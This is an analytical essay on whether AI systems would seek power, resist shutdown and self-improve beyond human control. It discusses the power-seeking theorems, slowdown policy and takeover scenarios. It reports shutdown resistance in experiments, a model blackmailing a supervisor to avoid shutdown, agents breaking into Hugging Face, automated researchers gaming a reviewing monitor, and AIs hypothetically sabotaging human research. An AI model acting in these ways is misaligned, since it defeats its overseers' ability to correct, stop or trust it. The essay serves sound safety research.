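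Designers could instead let the system accept any plan with at least, say, a 90 per cent chance of producing a proof. Working on the mathematicians' computers qualifies, so the system does not need more. But an attempted seizure with a 95 per cent chance of success also qualifies, since 0.95 × 0.99 is about 94 per cent. The goal gives the system no reason to prefer the seizure or to avoid it, so its designers would have to rule that plan out separately.

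A deadline helps more, because a system whose goal is to produce the best proof it can by midnight has no reason to survive or keep its computers after that. Until midnight, it still has some reason to avoid being switched off. LeCun said much the same about the coffee robot, which would no longer need to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. He added that people would have to be extremely stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes a similar remark by Pinker, who calls a system that pursues one goal and is oblivious to all others "artificially stupid" and doubts that an advanced society would ever give it power.

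The system's goal could also be to do what the mathematicians want. It would then ask for more computers and accept a refusal, and letting them switch it off would serve its goal. Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain what people want and treat an attempt to switch them off as evidence that they are doing something wrong. This avoids the conflict over the off switch, but the details of the goal matter a great deal. For example, a system that aimed to carry out as many instructions as possible could achieve this by persuading people to issue many easy ones.

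These limited goals show that power-seeking is not an inevitable result of intelligence, and that Omohundro was right to add "without special precautions". They help in practice only if developers can give a system the limited goal they intend. LeCun and Pinker mostly assume that developers can, while Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption. A system with the goal of proving one theorem by midnight may produce the same proof on every training problem as a system with the goal of proving as many as possible, and so get the same score.

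## Power-seeking in mathematical models and in observed AI systems

Whether the theorem-proving machine had reason to seize computers depended on the details of its goal. If few goals give a machine reason to seize power, developers who choose badly may still be lucky, but even careful developers could easily go wrong if nearly all goals do. Several researchers have tried to prove how common such goals are, and others have tested whether existing AI models resist shutdown. This work helps assess whether AI could dominate humans, but not whether AI development would run away.

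### A robot with four possible ends

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in a kitchen, a workshop or a garden. Its goal assigns a value to each of these four end states and to nothing else. If the values are independent random draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore the best plan three times in four, because it leads to three of the four states, even though the values aren't biased against being off.

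The result does not depend on how large the values are. Any four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest value in 6 of them. In each of those 6, swapping the value of being off with that of the kitchen, the workshop or the garden gives an assignment that favours staying on. These swaps produce the other 18 assignments.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this kind of counting into a general theory. The theory uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy chooses the actions that bring the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

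"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If a robot assigns each outcome a random value between 0 and 1, its power when off is 1/2, the average of the one value it can get. When it is on and can still go to three places, its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such values.

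### The general result

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and going right leads to a copy of every future that going left leads to, and perhaps to others. Futures are copies if they match after the states are relabeled. Turner and colleagues prove that, if the agent has no other way into either region, then for any reward function, going right is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states as going left, however much the agent discounts later rewards.

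Exact symmetry is rare in realistic environments, so "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also proves a result that requires less of it. The result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For most reward functions, such an agent will not stay forever in any particular state if it could settle in several others. Since these models usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost ends the game, while escaping keeps thousands of possible end states open. Escape is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's normal score.

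The theorems assume that the agent is optimal and that it can observe its whole environment. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, developers usually try to choose a good reward function. Turner and colleagues also describe an exception, an environment in which reaching the states with the most power is a detour for most goals.

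"Power-seeking" in this sense includes behaviour that nobody would find threatening. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it leaves the robot with fewer options.

### Systems that are not optimal

No AI system in practical use is optimal across all the situations it meets. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result does not require optimality. The decision procedure only has to be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one group of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting that leads to outcome A can be rearranged into n settings that lead to group B, and no two of the original settings share any of these. Then at least n times as many settings lead to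 B as to A.

In the simplified Pac-Man example, the player can meet a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and the values of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six orders favour the ghost and four favour a fruit, so n is 2. The theorem also covers a procedure that does no planning. It takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1, so five of its six settings lead to a fruit. The theorem does not apply to a program that always chooses the ghost, because that program is not retargetable.

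This generality makes the theorem less informative about superintelligence. If a lookup rule with six settings can have the tendency, then the tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side and doesn't require intelligence. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will also be more retargetable, so that most reward functions would produce power-seeking systems. They caution that the reward used in training may not become the trained system's goal.

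### Whether counting outcomes predicts behaviour

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes what people infer from the theorems, not the mathematics. His best objection uses a case he calls Dreamland, in which the designers replace the single shutdown state with a closed network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the robot can never leave. If the robot can choose among five such dreams or the three places, the best of the eight states is a dream 62.5 per cent of the time. With 27 dreams, it is 90 per cent. By the same counting argument, the robot now tends to enter the dream network, though it is no safer than before in any ordinary sense.

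Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states is a poor guide to what such an agent will do, including when it faces shutdown. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then developers have an easy way to make those agents harmless.

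A defender of the theorems could reply that outcomes in the outside world differ from one another much more than dreams do. This is reasonable, but it depends on a claim about which differences an AI system's goals will respond to, and the theorems seemed impressive largely because they did not need such claims.

Thorstad also imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning moral values among these acts favour harming her, but that does not make a person with ordinary morals likely to harm her. An agent with a fixed goal is not influenced by other goals it might have had. Those other goals matter only if developers could easily have produced one of them by mistake, and showing this requires a separate argument about how training goes wrong.

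### Which means random goals favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. His imaginary agent, Sia, assigns each possible outcome a number for how much she likes it. The numbers are independent of each other, have the same average and are as likely to be a given amount above it as below it. If Sia faces a one-off choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, and no later choices depend on it, she is equally likely to prefer either act.

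Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or faces later decisions. One favours acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known world, while another makes four worlds equally likely. Sia's expected liking for the uncertain act is an average of four random numbers, so it varies half as much as her liking for the known world. Acts with more variable scores are more often the best of several, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities that Sia chooses each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

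Sia is also biased towards choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and each day can either take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If every prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she lets the first one go nine times in ten. This is close to Turner and colleagues' result. She is also often more likely to keep her desires than to change them. In a simple case, keeping them lets her choose between two outcomes later, while changing them commits her to one. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

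Gallow does not find a general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which are survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Improving Sia's thinking might leave more to chance, because she cannot predict what she would choose afterwards. Having more choices can also conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can either stay safe and end the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans for the whole game begin with roulette, so if her desires are random and she sticks to the plan she picks, she will probably play.

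He adds that an act can remain very unlikely even when a bias favors it. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

Gallow's result depends on drawing Sia's values at random as much as Turner and colleagues' results depend on counting rearrangements. Because each value is drawn independently, the value Sia gives a world with 1,000 paperclips has no connection with the value she gives a world with 1,001. Such a draw would almost never produce the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, the kind of goal for which resources are most useful. If training tends to produce goals that increase steadily with some quantity, Gallow's analysis will understate the reasons to acquire resources. If it produces goals that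 include respect for people's wishes, both analyses may overstate the danger.

### From open options to domination

An agent can gain options without gaining power over people. Learning a language, for example, lets someone do more without limiting what anyone else can do. In the theorems, power is only the ability to do well at many possible goals, whereas domination requires the ability to interfere with people unchecked. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but write that they do not yet understand formally "if, when, or why" power-seeking would disempower other agents.

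Suppose the robot can reach six end states if it cooperates with people, because some projects need their help, and four different ones if it overpowers them. If the value of each state is drawn at random from the same distribution, the best state requires cooperation 60 per cent of the time. If people would permit only two of the six, the best state requires overpowering them two times in three. The counting is equally valid in both cases, so choosing between them requires facts about people, machines and the world. Gallow suggests that a future without humans might contain fewer choices, since other thinking agents keep creating new decisions. This is more persuasive for a system that still depends on human work than for a superintelligence that could replace it.

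The amount of power an agent seeks also matters, because it might want some extra options without wanting so many that people permanently lose control of their future. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to predict that loss of control. The theorems' results on shutdown come closest, because a system that people cannot switch off has escaped an important check, though that alone is not domination.

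### Trained goals and requests to stop

Developers don't intend to give AI systems random goals, so Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to include training in the model in 2023. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines their assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that a system has learned a reward function that leads to the best behaviour in every situation it met in training, and that all such reward functions are equally likely. Under these assumptions, training puts no limit on the values of the states ahead when the system meets a new situation. The swapping argument therefore works again, and a system that gives enough weight to the future will probably avoid shutdown.

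Thorstad has a convincing objection to treating every reward function that fits the training as equally likely. In his counterexample, a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an unattended albino snake either, even though the situation is new. Current AI models also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. If training makes switching off on request the best option for 99 robots in 100, then 99 in 100 will switch off, however many rooms they could have gone to instead. But it is an empirical question whether training carries over this well to shutdown, when the system has a great deal to lose by its own standards.

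In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved a related theorem that does not require random goals. He assumes that an agent's preferences are consistent in several ways and that it has no preference about tampering with its off button for its own sake. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, it will choose to make the button less likely to be pressed. Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A request can change what an AI system prefers too, if the system takes it as evidence of a mistake, as in Russell's proposal, or simply values people's wishes. This answer fails for a system that is indifferent to those wishes, so the outcome under Thornley's theorem also depends on what training produces.

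Developers may be able to use training to remove a system's preference for staying on. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button postponed shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button when more time means more coins. Cullen and colleagues rewarded theirs for having no preference between longer and shorter runs, and the agents learned to vary the length almost at random while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. But Thorstad points out that an agent that is indifferent to the length of a run will often stop early, even when a few more steps would bring a thousand coins.

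### Experiments with shutdown

The most comprehensive test that Thorstad discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of mathematical problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

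The models were told to finish the problems, and nothing indicated that shutdown had any purpose other than interrupting them. Schlatter and colleagues therefore tried clearer instructions. When they told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the instruction said to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent.

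Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind followed up the experiment with three leading models in 2025. They added to the stronger instruction that the way to shut down was to keep using the command, and resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be shut down and wiped out because a more capable system would replace them. This is strong evidence against a general survival drive in these models, because such a drive should have made them resist more when they learned that shutdown was permanent.

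Confused instructions explain most of the results but do not make them harmless. A model that removes an obstacle to its task because nobody clearly said the obstacle mattered more behaves much like Russell's coffee robot. Unlike the robot, these models changed their behaviour when clearly asked, as a system that gives weight to what people want would. The remaining 2 per cent could also matter at scale, because if people had to shut down a million copies of a model, 20,000 would resist.

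Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task, in which no model could cause serious harm. Most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually unsafe. The three most capable models resisted most, which might suggest that the problem grows with ability, but they came from only two companies, and both have since released newer models.

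In a test that became widely known through Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, the document describing the model's abilities and risks, researchers gave the model access to fictional emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Confusion about which instruction to follow is a poor explanation for this blackmail, since nobody had asked for anything like it.

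Role-play is a better explanation. The emails supplied a threat, a deadline and a secret, and a model trained on human writing may have continued the story as such stories usually go. The result shows that a model can find and use a harmful way to avoid shutdown, but it is weak evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary work. Blackmail by a model playing a part could still harm its victims as much as blackmail by one that wanted to survive. To separate the explanations, researchers could make the secret less conspicuous. They could also let the model finish its task before the shutdown, in which case it should stop resisting if it resisted only to complete the task, but not if it valued survival for its own sake.

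None of these experiments measured whether models acquire more computing power, money or access than a task needs. An incident in July 2026 is more relevant to that question, because OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation was scored. This fits agents seeking access as a means to a task better than it fits agents wanting power over people.

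## Whether goals survive repeated redesign

People trained the models in the shutdown experiments. In a self-improvement loop, AI systems would do more and more of the training, and each new system could end up with slightly different goals from the one that made it. A single badly trained superintelligence would be dangerous even without recursion, but recursion adds more points at which goals can change and may leave people less time to notice. These changes matter mainly for the claim that AI could dominate humans, although one argument about goals also gives a reason to doubt that the loop would run at all.

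### Why a system would protect its goals

Bostrom lists keeping the same final goal among the means that help with nearly any goal. Suppose the theorem-proving machine expects to prove 1,000 theorems, and could hand its computers to a more capable successor that could prove 10,000. If the successor cared only about chess, it would prove none. The machine judges the plan by its present goal, so it has reason to build only successors that share it. For the same reason, it should resist people who try to change its goal.

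If this is right, goals could survive repeated redesign. A laboratory that aligned the first system properly could expect each system to take care in aligning its successor. But a system with a mistaken goal would have just as much reason to pass it on and to prevent its correction. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly predicts that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, but not necessarily in ways that people would like.

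### Salib's puzzle

An AI system may have reason to pass its goal on to a successor but be unable to do so reliably. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) accepts the usual reasons for fearing a superintelligence and applies them to AI systems. If people cannot reliably give their goals to a more capable system, an AI system probably cannot either. A misaligned successor could destroy the original system or take its hardware, so a system able to improve itself would have good reason not to. Salib says that words such as "fear" can be read as metaphors for how such a system would act.

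Unlike people, an AI system might be able to copy its objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour during training, into its successor. Salib thinks this would often fail to preserve the system's goals. If the formula gives a machine credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same formula would be a more capable competitor for the same steel.

The machine could instead tie both systems to a single shared score. Salib objects that training may still leave a system with a different goal that coincided with the rewarded one only during training, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded a program for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were always scarce in training. When the researchers put the program in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before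 opening the last chest, although it needed only half of the keys.

In the same way, a machine rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same reward formula, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would be an improvement by the formula but a disaster by the first machine's own goal. The first machine can't copy that goal directly, because it is spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. A machine that retrained itself step by step could not easily undo the change either, since, as Salib points out, the changed system would not want to revert.

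Salib expects AI systems to recognise the danger of self-improvement before they are capable of it, and to become capable of it before they can align what they build. His evidence is that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first.

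### Whether this would stop the loop

Salib's argument shows that self-improvement is risky for the machine, but the risk can be worth taking. With the numbers above, the theorem prover should build its successor if the chance that the successor shares its goal is above 10 per cent. If its goal were a single proof, and the successor would raise the chance of finding it from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance of a shared goal would have to be about 91 per cent. Salib's argument therefore gives systems with bounded goals a much stronger reason to avoid self-improvement than systems with unbounded goals.

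Salib notes that companies stop running obsolete models, and he takes this as another reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. But a system that expects people to replace it also has less to lose, which could make gambling on a successor more attractive. If the theorem prover had time for only 100 more proofs before its retirement, a 1 per cent chance of a successor that shared its goal would be enough to justify the gamble.

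The machine might also solve alignment. Salib replies that if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would soon solve it too, because they can already improve AI. This assumes that alignment is about equally hard for people and machines. A machine with a simple goal has less to pass on than people do, and it could run thousands of tests on copies of itself. It could also make some improvements without solving alignment, because running the same weights on faster chips does not change its goals. Salib suspects that even a greatly accelerated copy might develop different priorities, but the risk is surely smaller than in training a new system. The worst case for people is a machine with mistaken goals that solves alignment for itself, because those goals would then survive every later redesign.

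A more practical reply is that the AI may have no say in the decision. Laboratories decide when to train a successor, and they train their models to carry out research tasks. They can retrain or replace a model that refuses, so the loop would tend to run on the systems least inclined to preserve their goals. Claude already does a growing share of the work on later versions of Claude. Salib's argument excludes AI tools that people use to improve AI and that have no grasp of their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger. His puzzle therefore gives little reason to expect a laboratory's loop to stop, but more reason to doubt the older picture of a single program that decides to rewrite itself.

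Competition could push an AI system to build a more capable successor even if it could choose not to. Several systems might each prefer that nobody build anything more capable, yet each go ahead because it expects the others to. Salib thinks AI systems could avoid such a race more easily than people can, because there might be only a few of them, they might show one another their code, and identical copies could predict one another's choices. However, reading another system's code helps only if the reader can find the goals in it, and the difficulty of finding goals in code is also what prevents a machine from copying its own.

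People could also keep improving AI regardless of what the machines agreed. Salib suggests that the machines might then secretly corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code and damage their hardware. This would slow a runaway, but only because AI systems had overridden a human decision.

Finally, a system may not care whether its successors share its goals. A model that aims only to finish tonight's experiment loses nothing if next year's model aims at something else, and a system that wants what people want should welcome a successor that serves them better. The models in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's shutdown experiment, for example, did not resist even when told that a more capable system would replace them. If later systems are similar, Salib's obstacle to recursive self-improvement largely disappears, but there is also little hope that a well-aligned first generation would protect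 its goals on people's behalf.

### How errors could compound

If the systems don't guard the intended goals, people have to make sure that every redesign preserves them. Suppose that each generation keeps the intended goals with a probability of 0.95, given that the one before it had them. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. The probability that all ten generations keep the goals is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. For twenty generations it is about 0.36. To raise the probability for ten generations to 0.95, a laboratory would need a probability of about 0.995 at each step.

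The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so success in one generation doesn't change the chance of success in the next. If one flaw in the training method caused every failure, the generations would mostly succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where they always did, the chance that all ten keep the goals would be 0.95 rather than 0.60.

It also assumes that nobody fixes the failures. Suppose a laboratory tests each new system before letting it build the next, and catches and fixes 80 per cent of failures. The chance of an uncorrected failure in each generation then falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Further tests can lower this chance a great deal, but only if they catch failures that the earlier tests miss.

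| Tests in each generation | Failures that slip through | Chance that all ten generations keep the intended goals |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 60% |
| one test that catches 80% of failures | 1% | 90% |
| three such tests that miss failures independently | 0.04% | 99.6% |
| three such tests with the same blind spots | 1% | 90% |

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute give reasons to expect shared blind spots. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps people to show that the next is safe. The assessment might draw on ten research papers that all find the new system safe. If the papers all depend on one mistaken assumption about how models behave, they are little better evidence than a single paper. AI systems with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share such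 an assumption.

The errors may also be hard for people to spot. Training on human feedback rewards research that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues stress that this could happen even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment research the first clear sign of a mistake could be a dangerous system already in use.

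Late repair would still help if it were possible. Suppose a generation with the wrong goals has an even chance of producing a successor with the right ones. The tenth generation would then have about a 91 per cent chance of having the intended goals, instead of 60 per cent, and the chance would hardly fall after that. A laboratory can also keep the weights of every earlier model and start again from the last one it trusts. But a system that protects its goals would resist both kinds of repair. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors if people no longer oversee the process well enough.

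### AI systems that do alignment research

The chance of success could rise above 0.95. If AI systems can improve training methods in general, they may also improve the methods that give a model its intended goals, and each generation could then be safer than the last. The best evidence so far is an Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known problems to reduce in smaller models, including deception, flattery of users and power-seeking.

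Five automated researchers worked on each problem at the same time. Each read the earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and tried again. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours. A method did not count if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics, or following instructions. The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test that the automated researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

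Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also proposed methods for seven of the problems. Each person had up to eight hours to work on one problem. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after a little over six hours on average. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas. The automated result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead probably came from luck in the scoring.

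One part of the study comes close to a step in the self-improvement loop. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised Opus's score in a safety audit to 65 per cent. The released version of Opus, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

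The result is impressive, but it covers one step between two models of similar ability, and the unfinished model had already received some training related to alignment. Sonnet was also optimising for the same audit that supplied the final score. That audit covered only the ten chosen problems, so a model could do well on it and still have a goal that was never tested. The study did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which any model in a self-improvement loop would undergo.

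Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, a system resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods reported as the best came from cheating. The figure includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues say their systems were not trying hard to avoid detection.

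The study succeeded on the kind of alignment research that is easiest to automate, because a computer could score each attempt within hours. Quick feedback also drives progress in ability. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a system works on its own for days, so each test of a remedy takes far longer. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than ability. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the most important questions have no clear score, such as whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in a far more capable system. The study supports the hope that AI will remove known faults quickly, but it provides little evidence about faults that nobody has thought to measure.

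### Less time for people to correct mistakes

Speed would matter even if each redesign were as reliable as before. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider what would follow if AI progress became ten times faster. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Suppose a model has a flaw that people need three months to find and fix. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, those three months would bring what now takes two and a half years, and several generations of models might already have learned from the flawed one. If AI also made safety work ten times faster, the fix would come after only three months' worth of progress at today's pace, but if it made safety work only three times faster, the fix would come after ten months' worth.

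Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up safety research, but they doubt that every safeguard would keep pace. Attack and defence might accelerate together in computer security, but a dangerous virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. They also expect people to lose practice as AI takes over the research, so fewer could spot faults in the process. Recent models have already become harder to oversee.

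Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance because normal policymaking would be too slow. Governments could limit how much AI ability may rise in a given period, or require a company to have adequate safeguards before it continues. But Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

### The call to slow down

Amodei (2026), who heads a company that builds these systems, reached a similar conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a group of more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

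By "pacing" he does not mean that companies should stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, which Anthropic has promised to do whatever the others decide.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
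3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently enough for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk.

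Many of the objections concern his motives. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, the technology investor David Sacks replied that a company that doesn't want to build superintelligence can simply not build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, compared the proposed cooperation to a cartel. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

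These are good reasons not to let the leading companies write the rules, but they do not show that the present pace is safe, because a company can profit from a true warning. Sacks also overlooks that if one company stops alone, its competitors will continue, and the most capable systems will then come from whoever was least willing to wait.

The same problem arises between countries. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global rule-making. Without an agreement that each side can check, either government could expect to lose its position by slowing down. This objection is most serious for Amodei's third step and much less serious for the first, since letting in evaluators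 need not delay a company much.

Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, a one-year delay would lead to many deaths. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it would reduce the danger, which nobody has measured. But Alberto mentions critics who think pacing is nowhere near enough and that people should stop developing the technology altogether.

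How much a slowdown would help also depends on the kind of error. Extra months are most useful for flaws that existing tests can find, because people can fix them before the flawed model trains the next one. Running the same tests for another year would do little about the shared blind spots that worry Bowkis and colleagues, so researchers would have to use the time to develop different tests.

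## Whether a self-improving system could overpower humanity

The last premise of the claim about domination is that the system could take power from people, which it might not be able to do even if it had good reason to. A runaway matters more for this premise than for the other two, because a system that improved much faster than everything around it might become too capable to resist before anyone had time to respond.

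### A decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book, Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. His answer depends mainly on how quickly the system improves. If it went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or weeks, two independent projects would be unlikely to make this transition at the same time, and the first could stop the others before they caught up. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it at once. *The polarity problem* similarly compares the time the first power-seeking AI needs to gain power with the time until the next one appears.

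At first, whoever controlled the system would have the advantage. The AI would gain that advantage only if the laboratory lost control of it, so a machine takeover would require the leading project to lose control of its AI as well as be ahead of the others.

In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers disputed a comparison between an AI takeover and the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men with better weapons. Some objected that European diseases killed many of the defenders and that local rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between people.

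The other comparison was the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. One reader thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so destroying a few cities might not have defeated it. Superior weapons are not decisive if their owner has too few of them. The United States was also already a large part of the world economy when it built the bomb.

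### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one of them three months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.2. If it doubles every month, the factor is 2^3, or 8, and if it doubles every week, the factor is about 8,000. Faster doubling widens the gap in capability even though the second laboratory still reaches each level exactly three months after the first.

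If capability means the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run, a factor of 8 is a large advantage in research but hardly enough to defeat the world's armies. The lead is decisive only if the leader can use those three months to keep the follower from ever catching up, for example by disabling its computers. If the follower copies enough of the leader's methods to halve the delay, the factor under monthly doubling falls from 8 to about 2.8.

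Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead could be decisive even without a sudden jump. He believes that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to a thirty-year lead then.

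In Kokotajlo's main example, the leader is six months ahead, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. By his own multipliers, the figure should be 5 to 50 years, so the lead would equal thirty years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as industrial progress. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and offered an improved version.

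### One system or a trading economy

A leader keeps its advantage only as long as others cannot obtain its discoveries. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a debate on a blog, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). A central question was whether others could obtain a leader's discoveries.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another and which keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had thought of them. Yet the team did not become dramatically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most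 of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson attributes this to the thousands of small insights that a useful tool needs, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expects AI systems to trade and copy improvements too, so that the whole economy speeds up and no single system gets far ahead of it.

Yudkowsky asked why the human brain took over the world and Engelbart did not. He answered that competitors differ in how quickly their output becomes part of what they work with. He saw the same difference between AI and the history of science, since Engelbart's tools did not improve the brains that had designed them. He also thought that AI systems with different designs would have trouble using one another's improvements, and that the first capable one might seize poorly defended computers and defend them against the rest.

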